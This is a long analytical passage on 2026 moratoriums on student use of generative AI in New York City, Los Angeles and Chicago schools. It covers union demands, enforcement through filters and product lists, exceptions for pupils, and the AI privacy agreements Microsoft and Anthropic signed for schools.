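No one at the announcement had a good answer about homework. A seventh grader who can't use a chatbot in class can still have one write an essay at home, and teachers had complained since March that the city's guidance ignored this. Samuels replied that schools had been dealing with AI cheating for years and would need parents' help. Officials have little control over what children do at home, but much of the cognitive offloading that the moratorium is supposed to prevent probably happens there, so the policy may change children's habits less than its supporters hope.

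### Critics who wanted less

Richard Buery of Robin Hood said that a blanket ban through middle school was "not the right call" and that schools would lose practical help. He said teachers were using AI tools to give pupils quicker feedback on classwork and to produce lessons that parents could use at home. The rules would still let teachers make such lessons with AI, but would stop pupils from getting feedback directly from a program. It is less clear whether teachers could pass on feedback that AI had drafted, since the city bars AI from grading.

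Julie Samuels, who runs the technology industry group Tech:NYC, was milder. She praised the mayor and chancellor for listening to all sides, but recommended giving high school students more than an hour a week with AI career tools in the future. Gioino also mentions an open letter in which more than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, called for compulsory computer science and AI education in high schools. The moratorium doesn't apply to high schools, so the letter isn't really an argument against it.

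Gioino found a sharper contrast at Alpha School, a private school in the financial district a few miles from the school where Mamdani spoke. Alpha charges close to $65,000 a year and teaches academic subjects for two hours a day with AI tutoring software. The city's rules don't apply to it, so its ten-year-olds can use AI tutors that are off limits to children the same age in nearby public schools. Sal Khan and Jean-Claude Brizard warned about this kind of division.

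Still, the public school pupil may not be missing anything valuable. Alpha says its students rank in the top 1 to 2 percent nationally, but it doesn't have to report results to the state, and children whose parents can pay such fees would probably score well anywhere. Reporters who obtained its internal documents found badly structured AI-written lessons and illogical multiple-choice questions.

### What the UFT president asked for

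No one from the UFT spoke at the announcement. When a reporter asked why, Mamdani said the policy had broad support and mentioned that Weingarten had endorsed it that morning.

Mulgrew's response was cooler than Weingarten's. In a UFT statement, he said the ban on individual screens through second grade "makes sense," as do the limits for grades three to eight, but he said the AI rules left "many questions unanswered." He wanted to know how the Education Department would be "more aggressive in demanding the products it purchases have AI safeguards." Without that, he said, schools and individual teachers would have to work out after the fact whether their software complied.

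Mulgrew did not set an explicit condition for lifting the moratorium in that statement. The closest he came was his demand that the city start "at the source," with the companies. If he meant it as a condition, it differs greatly from Mamdani's. The mayor wants evidence that a product helps children learn, whereas a company could meet Mulgrew's demand by protecting pupils' data and blocking harmful content, even if its product didn't help them learn.

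A week later, the UFT and the AFT announced legally enforceable protections of this kind with Microsoft (Merod, 2026, *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*). The unions had been negotiating for months, so Mulgrew presumably knew the agreement was coming when he told the city to press its suppliers harder.

His relations with City Hall may also have affected his tone. The UFT had endorsed Mamdani for mayor, but that week the two were in court over a pay raise for school staff that the City Council had passed and the mayor's office was trying to block, according to Fox Business' *Mamdani bans generative AI for students until 9th grade*.

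### The Technology in Schools Coalition

A new advisory body, the Technology in Schools Coalition, will inform the decision about what follows the moratorium. City Hall said the coalition would include students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union partners and experts, and would assess both the moratorium and the pilots. In April 2027, it is due to recommend policies for future school years.

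Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC and Robert Carroll, a state assemblymember with a similar bill in Albany, came forward as members of the coalition on the day of the announcement. Tech:NYC represents companies that would like schools to use more AI, while Carroll wants to restrict it, so the coalition will include some disagreement.

The coalition was slow to start. In late November the school system still wrote on its page that the city "is forming" the coalition and told readers to check back for its website. As of early December, the city doesn't seem to have published a list of members or reported a meeting. If the coalition begins work in January, it will have about three months before its report is due, two months before the end of the school year.

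The city will also have trouble measuring the moratorium's effects. The rule took effect in every elementary and middle school at once, so there are no similar city schools to compare them with. City officials admitted in September that they had little hard data on how much AI schools had been using, and they declined to release the results of their own survey, Chalkbeat reported. If reading scores rise next spring, nobody will be able to tell whether the absence of AI contributed. Schools that never used AI tutors haven't changed, and without the survey results, outsiders can't identify the schools that used them.

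The pilots could produce better evidence, but their current design makes that difficult. Schools apply to take part, so participating schools are likely to have more enthusiastic teachers than other schools. Students also use the programs very little. A student who spends 15 minutes a week on Quill will have used it for about nine hours by the end of a 36-week school year. The Tennessee students practiced with Khan Academy for much longer and gained about three percentile points. Even if the program works, the effect of nine hours would probably be too small to detect on a state test.

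The city could still learn more from the pilot. If more schools apply than it can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the selected schools with the others. It could also test students before and after the pilot on the skill each program teaches, without the program's help. Neither step would reveal much about younger children. For them, the coalition will have to rely on parents' and teachers' impressions and on research from elsewhere, roughly the same evidence Mamdani and Samuels had when they imposed the moratorium.

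## Los Angeles and other school districts

On September 2, the day Mamdani announced New York's moratorium, members of a Los Angeles school board committee learned that their district already had a stricter one. Staff at the Los Angeles Unified School District, the country's second-largest, had blocked generative AI on school devices for about 378,000 students, covering every grade. The elected board hadn't voted for this.

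Chicago has moved more slowly. By September, most members of its school board had signed a pledge to stop the use of generative AI for three years, but in early December the city's schools still had no moratorium.

### Screens first

The Los Angeles school board began with screen time. On April 21, five weeks before Weingarten's speech, it voted unanimously to have district staff write a screen-time policy for the 2026–27 school year. *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reports that the policy had to set a maximum for each grade, end the use of devices through first grade and stop pupils from browsing YouTube or other streaming sites on their own.

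Schools Beyond Screens had campaigned for this for more than a year. The terms the board set in April were about screens, but one member of the group, Sandra Martinez Roe, the mother of a fourth grader, was at least as worried about generative AI, which she called unregulated and poorly vetted. She wanted the district to spend the money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants.

The district's history probably made the board receptive. In 2013 the district set out to give an iPad to each of its 650,000 students. The project stalled and led to an FBI investigation of the contracts, which ended without charges. The district's AI chatbot failed a decade later, and Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026) reports that the superintendent resigned amid a federal investigation into the chatbot contract.

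Richard Culatta of ISTE+ASCD, who opposes fixed limits on screen time, objected that tracking minutes would burden teachers. Software reduces that burden. Douglas Le, the district's interim chief information officer, said it can record pupils' use of apps "to the second," and that families, teachers and the board will eventually be able to see the figures. But teachers still have to plan the rest of the lesson when a class has used up its minutes.

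In June the board unanimously adopted the policy itself. Pupils get no screens until second grade, and the permitted time then rises with age. The rule for the youngest pupils took effect when school began, and the district is phasing in the limits for older pupils during the year. Chicago campaigners who want to copy the policy describe it more narrowly, as a ban on giving each child a device before second grade.

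In June, the board created a temporary committee to draft recommendations on AI but set no limits on it. Weingarten had called for an end to student-facing AI in elementary schools weeks earlier.

### The block nobody had announced

The committee first met on September 2. Its chair, Kelly Gonez, thought the previous year's AI policy was still in force until the district's chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, and its head of technology explained that it wasn't (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

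Under the old policy, students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools at school with supervision. They first had to complete a digital citizenship lesson and review the district's rules on responsible use, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

Los Angeles's rules did not permit elementary pupils to use generative AI even before Weingarten asked districts to keep it from them, though fourth graders had used the app that produced the sexualized Pippi Longstocking images. The pupils who lost a right in September were teenagers, whom the AFT would allow to use AI with an educator supervising.

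Senior administrators imposed the block on their own authority. They said they were acting in the spirit of the board's June vote on screen time. That justification is weak, because the board had set up a separate committee to decide about AI. Nick Melvoin, who sponsored the April resolution and sits on the committee, didn't object to the block, but he noted that it "didn't really come from the board" and expressed "some discomfort." Gonez largely agreed with the block. Administrators could presumably also lift it on their own authority.

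Axios reported that Los Angeles imposed its moratorium hours after New York, but New York's announcement probably did not prompt it. The software was already blocking AI when the committee heard about the moratorium.

The NYC Mayor's Office called the city's policy the "Nation's Broadest Generative AI Moratorium in Schools." It is the broadest by number of pupils, but the Los Angeles policy covers more grades. A tenth grader in the Bronx can practice algebra with an approved AI program for 20 minutes a week, while one in Los Angeles can't use such a program on a school laptop.

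Teachers in Los Angeles may still use AI on district devices. The district has no policy on pupils' use of their own phones and computers, although the block still applies if they log in with a school account.

Bridie Lee, a leader of Schools Beyond Screens, told the committee that "perhaps our work here is done." However, Sadaqatmal told Dale that the district would "continue to be adaptive as needed," and Gonez didn't expect the pause to last forever (Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Before the meeting, Gonez had said that success would mean both protecting pupils and preparing them for the world after graduation. Anya Meksin, the deputy director of Schools Beyond Screens, wanted the district to start again from a more basic question, "what is the benefit of these tools in education?" (Dale, in *How will LAUSD students use AI?*).

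### What the committee has done since

The committee scheduled five more meetings, on October 21, December 9, January 20, March 3 and April 7. It is due to give the full board recommendations by the end of the school year. New York's advisory coalition is due to report in April, so the two largest districts will probably decide at about the same time what follows their moratoriums, with little chance to learn from each other's results.

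The committee doesn't seem to have announced any decision in October. In mid-November the district said it would survey parents, students and staff to help decide how schools should use AI, according to Yu's *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (2026). Long Beach, a smaller district nearby, had already begun surveying students and families while it evaluated AI use in its classrooms, LAist's *LBUSD is evaluating AI use in the classroom* (2026) reported in late October.

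Surveys can help the two boards learn what families will accept, but not whether a fourth grader learns more about fractions with an AI tutor. A district that has blocked AI for everyone can't learn that from its own classrooms either. Los Angeles hasn't announced anything like New York's high-school pilots, in which some pupils still use the products the city wants to evaluate.

Google announced that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. Yu (2026) reported in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* on November 9 that the Los Angeles district was reviewing the announcement. By early December, the district had blocked the AI summaries in Google's search results.

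### Chicago's pledge

In November 2026, Chicago voters elected all 21 members of their school board for the first time. Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parent group that lobbies for student privacy, used the campaign to extract promises. In July it asked every candidate to sign a "Pledge to Protect Human-Centered Education," which had four parts:

- a three-year moratorium on generative AI, during which the district would write a policy with public input;
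- a chief privacy officer;
- screen limits in every grade, with no device for each child before third grade;
- a ban on collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, except where the support plan of a pupil with a disability requires it.

According to Chalkbeat, the moratorium covers educators as well as students, which goes further than anything the AFT has proposed. It would bar a Chicago teacher from using a chatbot to draft a worksheet, which the AFT's plan would allow in any grade. Even so, most candidates backed by the Chicago Teachers Union (CTU), an AFT affiliate, had signed by mid-August, according to Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026).

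The pledge's biometric ban, which covers voiceprints and has no end date, could matter as much as its three-year moratorium. Many Chicago elementary schools use Amira, which must record a child's voice to work. The district calls Amira "evidence-based" and says it supplements ordinary teaching. If the board treated Amira's recordings as biometric data, as the campaigners do, a second grader without a disability plan could not use the program even after the moratorium ended.

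Cassie Creswell, who runs the parent group, made a strong case for the privacy officer. She told the board in August that about two-thirds of the products in the district's public database had no data agreement listed, although Illinois has required districts to post them for more than five years. Khan Academy wasn't in the database, according to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting*. A district with such incomplete records would have trouble carrying out any moratorium.

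Her claim about Google's chatbot, Gemini, had less support. In August she warned that Chicago was "on the verge" of giving every high school student a chatbot that could do their homework. The district called this misleading. It later said officials had considered an "aspirational plan" for Gemini but put it on hold in May, after teachers advised them to get schools ready and train educators first. Creswell counted the decision as an early win for her campaign, but if the district's dates are right, it came about two months before the pledge.

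The district has otherwise defended its existing approach, pointing out that state officials cite its AI guidebook as a model. High school students spent the summer designing an AI advisory council and drafting a guide for their classmates.

Several candidates refused to sign the pledge or held back. Victor Henderson, a candidate for board president, worried that it would keep students from learning about the technology. Ellen Rosenfeld, unopposed in her district, shared many of the group's concerns but didn't want to commit herself for years and wasn't sure the board had the authority. Even Debby Pope, who signed, told Chalkbeat that an outright ban might make it harder to teach students about AI's pitfalls.

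### How the signers fared

According to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools*, 24 of the 46 candidates and 13 of the 21 members then on the board had signed by September 4. Many people were both candidates and board members.

At least seven signers won in November. They include the new president, Jessica Biggs, and six district members: Claudia Peralta, Ebony DeBerry, Debby Pope, Norma Rios-Sierra, Karen Zaccor and Che "Rhymefest" Smith. Two more, Jason Dones and Michilla Blaise, held narrow leads the morning after the election, according to *Chicago School Board Election Results* (Kelleher, 2026). A majority on the new board is 11 votes.

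The results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Biggs beat both Henderson, who had refused to sign, and Hilario Dominguez, who had signed four days before Biggs. In Zaccor's district, all three candidates on the organizers' scorecard had signed. Two incumbents who signed, Ed Bannon and Jitu Brown, lost to challengers who hadn't signed by late summer, but those challengers outspent them by about six to one and nine to one.

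Money and the power of the CTU dominated the campaign. The outgoing board mostly sided with the union, while candidates backed by groups that favor school choice appeared to have won a thin majority on the new one, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026). Support for a moratorium doesn't follow the board's usual division, however. Many of the pledge's signers were union allies, but Biggs signed it without the union's backing.

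The signatures have not yet led to a vote for a moratorium. Creswell's group pointed out in September that the sitting board could act at once, and 13 signers were enough to pass an ordinary measure. Three months later, the board had not adopted one. Its members may have had doubts like Pope's, and their budget relied on $150 million in state money that hadn't arrived.

On December 3, Zaccor asked for an update at a committee meeting. The district's chief information officer, Ed Wagner, said his office was about to test filters to remove AI summaries from Google searches and was looking at other search engines. The district was also drafting an AI policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts. Kelleher (2026), in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*, reported no word on a moratorium.

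At the same meeting, Jennifer Toure said she learned only afterward that her young children had watched television or done a Khan Academy lesson at school. She asked whether she should then cut their screen time at home. Macquline King, the superintendent, said the district would have to work out with its unions how to tell parents. Los Angeles plans to give families that information through an app. Parents could use it to adjust screen time at home, whatever the board decides about AI.

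The new board takes office in January. Biggs has promised explicit goals for reading and mathematics through second grade, with quarterly public progress reports. The goals and reports could make it harder to drop Amira if the district still believes the program helps struggling readers.

### Did the districts adopt the AFT's plan?

A week after New York's announcement, the AFT wrote in a press release that Los Angeles, NYSUT and New York City had adopted "a similar framework" to the one in Weingarten's speech. In the same release, Weingarten described New York as "adopting our framework," which is a claim of influence and not just resemblance. The evidence for influence is quite different from the evidence for resemblance.

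| | AFT plan | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades in which pupils may not use AI | Elementary school | 2-K to 8 (generative AI) | All grades (generative AI on district devices or accounts) |
| AI for older pupils | Allowed if an educator supervises | High school pilots and career programs only | None |
| Screens for the youngest | None through grade 2, including online tests | No individual devices through grade 2; tests allowed | None through grade 1 |
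| Screens for older pupils | No set limit | Recommended daily limits, grades 3 to 8 | Limits that loosen with age |
| Companion chatbots | None until at least 16 | None in any grade, at school | No separate rule reported |
| Duration of the AI rule | No end date | 2026–27, and the mayor may extend it | 2026–27, pending review |
| Exceptions | For screens only, such as special needs | Assistive technology in formal support plans; translation | None reported for AI |
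| Teachers' own use of AI | Allowed | Allowed with limits | Allowed |

New York's rules cover all three demands the AFT listed in its release, though the moratorium on AI lasts only a year.

The resemblance is weaker in Los Angeles, where the screen ban ends one grade earlier and the AI ban includes students whom Weingarten would allow to use AI. The district presumably blocks companion chatbots on its devices along with other generative AI, but unlike the AFT, it doesn't seem to have treated them as a separate danger. NYSUT's ban on student-facing AI ends at second grade, so it left out much of the AFT demand that drew the most attention in May.

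"Similar" is a loose word, and on a generous reading all three fit it. The claim of influence is harder to defend.

New York State United Teachers endorsed Weingarten's plan by name. But it is part of the AFT and doesn't run any schools, so its endorsement is little evidence that the plan persuaded anyone outside the union.

The Los Angeles school board ordered its screen limits on April 21, before the speech, so it can't have taken them from there. If either side borrowed from the other, it was more likely Weingarten. Her April 19 column had no age limits, but by May 27, after the Los Angeles vote, she was calling for a screen ban for young children. She may well have reached that position independently, since Utah's legislature had already passed something similar.

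The administrators who blocked AI after the speech cited the school board's vote on screens. The board had declined to limit AI in June. The AFT's change of position could also have influenced the administrators, since it made a strict policy look less unusual, but nobody involved appears to have said so.

No official in New York or Chicago seems to have credited the speech either. Mamdani mentioned Weingarten only as a supporter of a policy he had already chosen. The Chicago campaigners did start after May, but they cited a Brookings report and the example of Los Angeles to the board. In Los Angeles, Lila Byock, the founder of Schools Beyond Screens, saw the two moratoriums as proof that "the people have the power" to take schools back from corporate influence.

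The best evidence on the AFT's side is still Weingarten's remark in June that unnamed districts had cited her ten points. These could be smaller districts whose decisions drew little attention.

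## How schools try to enforce the bans

A fourth grader with a school Chromebook can reach generative AI through a chatbot's website, a search engine's AI summaries, or a chatbot built into a reading program. Districts can block the website themselves, but they need a more precise filter to remove the summaries and usually need the publisher's help to remove the built-in chatbot.

Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor who studies AI, told Klein that turning off generative AI across whole schools would be very difficult and perhaps impossible. He thought districts announcing a ban probably meant something narrower, such as turning off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve math problems for pupils.

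### Deciding what counts

New York City Public Schools defines generative AI by its ability to create new content, and the moratorium covers it only where pupils use it, so officials may have to sort the functions within a single product. An invented reading program for a fourth-grade class shows how the rules would apply:

| Function | Would New York allow it? |
|---|---|
| A library of e-books | Yes |
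| A quiz that picks easier or harder questions from a fixed set | Yes |
| A chatbot that answers a child's questions about the story | No |
| A planner that writes worksheets for the teacher | Yes, after a privacy review |
| A tool that grades the child's essay for the teacher | No, because staff may not grade with AI |

EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) notes that some products combine tools for teachers with tools for pupils, which makes it harder to tell when a teacher checks the output. EdReports counts adjusting the difficulty of an exercise as a function of student-facing AI, whereas New York restricts only generative AI. A publisher and a city official could therefore disagree about whether a product contains student-facing AI even if they agree on what it does.

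Generative AI can also be hard to tell apart from other AI. Lee pointed out that predictive text used to run on an older kind of AI and now sometimes runs on generative AI. A pupil would see little difference, so an official may have to ask the company which kind its software uses.

New York's definition may also miss programs that do a pupil's work by other means. At the September press conference, State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former math teacher, recalled Photomath, an app released years before ChatGPT that let students photograph a problem and get the answer with every step written out. An app that did this with fixed rules might fall outside the moratorium, even though a child could copy from it with as little thought as from a chatbot.

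### Blocking websites

Los Angeles uses a web filter called Lightspeed. According to Dale, it stops pupils from opening any website or app in its AI category on a district Chromebook. Filtering by category means staff don't have to list every chatbot. David Cooper, the district's senior director of information technology, said a comparable tool covers tablets.

Such a filter depends on accurate categories. A new homework chatbot can get through until somebody classifies it, and a harmless site in the wrong category is blocked. Los Angeles doesn't seem to have published figures on how often either happens. Sites with many uses are harder to filter. Canva, a popular graphics program, includes some AI features that generate visuals and layouts. A district that blocks the whole site also blocks its ordinary drawing and design tools. To keep those tools, the district has to find another way to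 remove the AI.

In December 2025, Chicago's school district began blocking AI products it hadn't approved, Education Week reported. Companies therefore have to get approval, but the district can block only the products it recognizes as AI. In New York, BetaNYC lists ChatGPT, Claude and similar services as blocked in every grade.

Filters were also the main tool in the first round of bans. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, a month before New York, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to Mills Rodrigo. By August 2023, leaders in Los Angeles and New York, the two largest districts, had changed their minds about chatbots and were moving toward allowing ChatGPT.

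### Gemini and Google Search

Google's chatbot, Gemini, comes preloaded on many New York pupils' Chromebooks, Chalkbeat (2026) reported. When a reporter asked on September 2 whether the city would disable it, Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, discussed other products but not Gemini. Advocates who had met with city officials said they were told it would be shut off.

In April, the blog NYC Public School Parents (2026) complained that the Education Department had recently added Gemini to TeachHub and was encouraging teachers to use it. Under the September rules, the city could reverse course for younger pupils by removing Gemini, while keeping it for teachers' planning.

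The bans are harder to enforce on search engines because pupils need them for ordinary research. Google now summarizes results with generative AI by default and offers an "AI mode." Common Sense Media, a nonprofit focused on children and technology, rated both features "unacceptable" for children, citing wrong answers and a failure to respond to signs of unsafe behavior.

Los Angeles first told pupils not to interact with the AI summaries in search results. This was a weak solution, because children can't easily forget an answer they have already seen. The district has since blocked the summaries, which suggests that a determined district can remove AI from the results page. But it can't remove AI from every website the results link to, and Klein points out that those sites may contain unlabeled AI-generated text.

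### New York's list of 38 products

Web filters don't solve the problem of AI built into lesson software. At the press conference, Brady said New York City will have the AI in these products turned off where possible, and schools will stop using any product where it can't be. She said the rule applied to Amira, a program that listens to children read, and to "any HMH products."

Mayor Mamdani said that "more than 38" programs were affected but didn't name them, promising that "the specifics of those tools will be sent out" (NYC Mayor's Office transcript). Keri Rodrigues, who leads a national parents' organization, called the announcement "a political mess" (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*). In the spring, the Education Department had refused to tell advocates which AI products schools used. It cited nondisclosure agreements with the companies, according to NYC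 Public School Parents.

Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) made the full list public on October 23, after reporters had requested it for more than a month. The city's policy page still didn't include it in late November. Teachers can check whether a tool is approved on a website that requires a staff login, but the city tells parents to ask the principal.

The list includes widely used reading and math curriculums, tests, and a chatbot the Education Department developed itself. Chalkbeat contacted the companies behind all 38 products. Several said that their products didn't use the kind of AI the city prohibits and that they didn't know why officials had flagged them.

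HMH had already raised a similar objection in September, when a spokesperson said "there is no student-facing AI in Into Reading." Into Reading is HMH's elementary reading curriculum and the most popular of the three that New York requires schools to choose from. If the spokesperson is right, pupils using it should lose nothing under a ban. Brady may still have been right about HMH's other products, but teachers needed to know before classes began which ones were meant.

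A few companies told Chalkbeat that they had turned off their AI and that the city had cleared their products. In late October, six weeks into the school year, the department was still working with companies to find out whether they could disable their AI functions. It isn't clear whether pupils could keep using those functions in the meantime.

### What pupils lose

How much pupils lose depends on how much of a product the AI provides. If a publisher can remove the chatbot from a digital textbook, pupils keep the text and exercises, and can ask a teacher instead of the chatbot to explain a paragraph. If the publisher can't remove it, pupils lose the whole book.

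Amira is different because its main function is to listen to a child read aloud and respond. When the city announced the rules, 222 of its approximately 1,600 schools were using the program. If the city banned the listening feature, first graders would still see words on a screen, but the program could not correct their reading, and teachers would lose a quick way to test early reading.

But a program can recognize speech without generating content, so Amira could in principle keep listening and reply only with prompts its staff had written in advance. City officials don't seem to have said whether that would satisfy them, and an Amira spokesperson said in September that the company had asked for clarity.

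Some families will be glad to see such programs go. Council Member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints the year before from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to AI programs. He said teachers and the principal didn't want the software either, and he blamed a small faction in the Education Department for pushing it.

Chalkbeat reported in September that it was unclear how officials would decide whether a company had removed enough AI from its product. A reasonable check would be to sign in as a fourth grader, try every function and repeat the test after each update, which is manageable for 38 products. Without such a test, the city has to rely on what the companies tell it.

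The bans may also change the products. Kelly Clancy, the New York parent organizer, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Meg Leta Jones, the Georgetown professor who criticized parts of the AFT's plan, thought districts could have the most problematic pupil functions turned off, although she preferred decisions by schools or communities to districtwide mandates. The companies that satisfied New York are early evidence for their view. But New York has about 900,000 pupils, and a small district couldn't count on the same response unless companies let all their customers turn those functions off.

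### New purchases and software updates

New York principals can buy small amounts of software directly from any company, but for larger purchases they generally have to choose one with a citywide contract. Chalkbeat reported that the 38 products came from those contracts, so the list could miss AI programs that schools bought directly.

When the city lifted its summer freeze on software purchases, it added a review by technology, legal and contracts staff for any request under $25,000. Deputy Chancellor Lindsey Oates warned principals that the reviews would "take some time." The rule is aimed at chatbots, but it may also delay purchases of other software, such as a simple typing program.

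Every tool also has to pass the ERMA review, which checks data privacy and security but doesn't yet cover bias or whether children learn from a product. In its September press release, the NYC Mayor's Office promised an "exhaustive review" of all classroom technology that would consider safety, research and learning results. The city would bar any tool it didn't judge "mission-critical to learning." This standard is much higher than ERMA's, and if officials apply it strictly, they could remove a lot of software that contains no AI.

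Even a careful review can go out of date when a company adds AI to a program that schools already use. Chancellor Kamar Samuels acknowledged that, partly for this reason, schools might have more AI tools than the city had identified. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies "absolutely must communicate that to us," but he didn't say what would happen to a company that didn't. A district can make this demand enforceable by writing control over new features into its contracts. The teachers' unions have also sought such control from AI companies.

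Neither New York nor Los Angeles seems to have published the cost of this work, including staff time to review products and the price of replacing any that schools have to drop.

### How pupils get an exception

In New York, the team that writes a pupil's individualized education program or 504 plan decides whether the pupil needs assistive technology. When a reporter asked whether teachers could use their own discretion for other pupils with disabilities, Brady said they could discuss additional technology with the school's coordinator for these plans. Teachers apparently can't approve a tool alone.

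Brady's examples were easy cases. She presented eye-tracking software as an exemption from the screen limits, but eye tracking doesn't require generative AI. A program that uses generative AI to rewrite a science text for a pupil with dyslexia would be a better test. The pupil could use it if their plan required it. If no plan requires it, the city promises access to "other necessary tools" but doesn't explain how a school should decide what is necessary.

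The same uncertainty affects English learners, who don't get one of these plans just because they are learning the language. The city exempts its own translation app but hasn't made clear whether a fifth grader who just arrived from Ecuador could also use a chatbot that both translates a history lesson into Spanish and explains it.

The city separately exempts reading and mathematics assessments from its screen limits, but its list of flagged products includes assessment tools. A second grader could therefore take a screening test on a tablet, but without the part that relies on generative AI. No family seems to have publicly challenged the refusal of an exception.

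### Relying on trust

When reporters asked how New York would hold teachers to the rules, Mamdani said the city trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to comply. He announced no penalties for staff, and a teacher who exceeds the recommended screen limits isn't breaking a rule.

*AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) reports that a month into the school year, high school students were finding AI in slideshows, quizzes and posters anyway. Yelani Joseph, a junior in Brooklyn, said the captions in a health lesson on reproduction were "genuine gibberish." Juno Hayes, a senior, gathered signatures against an AI-generated poster of the school's hawk mascot, and the poster eventually came down.

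These uses appeared to follow the letter of the rules, which let staff prepare materials with AI. A third-grade teacher may likewise generate a worksheet with a chatbot, and the children will read AI-written text without using the chatbot themselves. The Education Department told Gould it would look into any allegation that teachers had broken the limits. The students' accounts don't show how well elementary schools are complying, since all the students whose grades Gould gave were in high school.

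The rules are weaker after school. The city says it will give after-school providers guidance in line with its policy, but many of these programs are run by another agency or by community groups. Los Angeles has no way to stop a pupil from doing schoolwork with AI on a personal phone.

New York relies on discipline to police the use of AI in homework. Education officials say schools should treat cheating with AI like plagiarism, with consequences ranging from a meeting with parents to suspension. Teachers complain that such cheating is hard to prove. Samuels promised to work with schools on clearer "detection mechanisms," but students told Gould that detection software often gets it wrong. Sika Agbkou, now 16, said a teacher had accused her of using AI on an essay two years earlier. Her father cleared her by showing the teacher the record of her work in Google Docs. Schools could avoid many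 of these disputes by having pupils write important essays by hand in class, though that would leave less time for teaching.

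## Binding agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

In May 2026, Weingarten said that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed "in principle" to her "gold standard" of safety and privacy for AI in schools. Microsoft signed a binding version in September, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have signed by early December.

These contracts are the clearest case of AI companies accepting one of the ten points. The talks began before the speech, however, so the contracts were not a response to it. They cover only how companies handle data and design products, and leave each district to decide whether its elementary students use AI.

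Microsoft's contract doesn't mention the tech tax, which the union hadn't raised with the companies in May. None of the three companies seems to have taken a public position on the tax or on keeping AI away from elementary pupils.

### Anthropic's pledge in July

In July, Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, a free version of its Claude chatbot for verified K-12 educators in the United States. Pupils can't have accounts, so it isn't student-facing AI. Anthropic promised not to train its models on teachers' conversations, and said it was working with the AFT to align its terms with the "gold standards" the union was developing. Since those standards weren't finished, that work committed the company to very little. Weingarten still contributed a friendly statement to the launch.

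A commentator on the website of the National Education Policy Center, a research group at the University of Colorado, mocked Weingarten for this and objected that Anthropic wanted pictures of teachers' staff IDs and was encouraging teachers to upload class rosters, attendance and diagnostic data. Such uploads can put a first grader's name, attendance record and reading scores into a chatbot even if the child has never used one.

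The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main federal law on student records, restricts what schools may share about identifiable pupils. Anthropic had advertised protections in line with FERPA, but in August it clarified that teachers who uploaded student work might still break the law without further approval from their district, according to Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*. A child's essay about home, unlike a blank fractions worksheet, may identify the child. Schools can share such records with a company that works under their control, but a teacher who signs up alone usually can't make that arrangement for the district.

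Anthropic responded in late August by releasing a version for whole districts. According to *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, the school or district holds the privacy agreement and manages the accounts, and teachers who had already signed up with a district email address move into the district's account. The *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), which sets terms for public schools, took effect on August 28. This solves the problem in districts that sign up, but teachers elsewhere still have to ask before uploading an essay.

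### What Microsoft signed

Weingarten and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signed the first binding agreement on Labor Day, September 7, and announced it two days later with Michael Mulgrew of the UFT. The agreement, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), is formally between Microsoft and the academy, which is the AFT's company-funded training project. Weingarten signed for the academy, though news reports generally described the agreement as a deal between Microsoft and the unions. The AFT can help enforce it, but no school district is a party.

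The 31-page contract sets out ten principles. It covers generative AI products that Microsoft designs and markets mainly for students, educators and administrators, as long as these users log in under an agreement between their school and Microsoft.

A district can enforce the protections only after adding them to its own contract. It can put them into an existing privacy or licensing agreement, and the wording may differ from the academy's as long as the protections are at least as strong. Microsoft had 90 days from signing, until December 6, to make this possible, but chose an earlier date, November 1. In a fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, Microsoft promises that districts won't have to renegotiate or renew anything.

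*Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Smith said at the announcement that the protections would take effect for every district on November 1, even if the district took no action. But the principles bind Microsoft only for customers who have "opted in." Microsoft may well follow the same rules for everybody, since running two systems would be a nuisance. A district that wants to be able to sue over the principles should still add them to its contract. Neither Microsoft nor the AFT seems to have said how many districts have added them to their contracts.

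### What happens to a pupil's data

If a fourth grader asks a Microsoft reading program what a word means, the question, the program's reply and the laptop's identifier all count as student data. So do grades, disciplinary records, voice recordings and any information the program retains about the child. Teachers' data gets the same protection.

Microsoft may not sell any of this data or use it for advertising. It also may not train AI models on the data, even after removing names. The training ban covers data collected before signing and continues after the contract ends. The one exception is for safety and security. If a child types something that suggests self-harm, Microsoft may use the message to improve the software that detects such messages, but not to improve its general-purpose models. If the academy asks, a senior Microsoft officer must confirm in writing every year that the company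 has complied.

Under other clauses, Microsoft needs a district's written approval to log keystrokes, build long-term profiles of students or collect biometric data such as voiceprints. Microsoft obtained an exemption from these limits for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students practice presentations and rely on audio of their speech.

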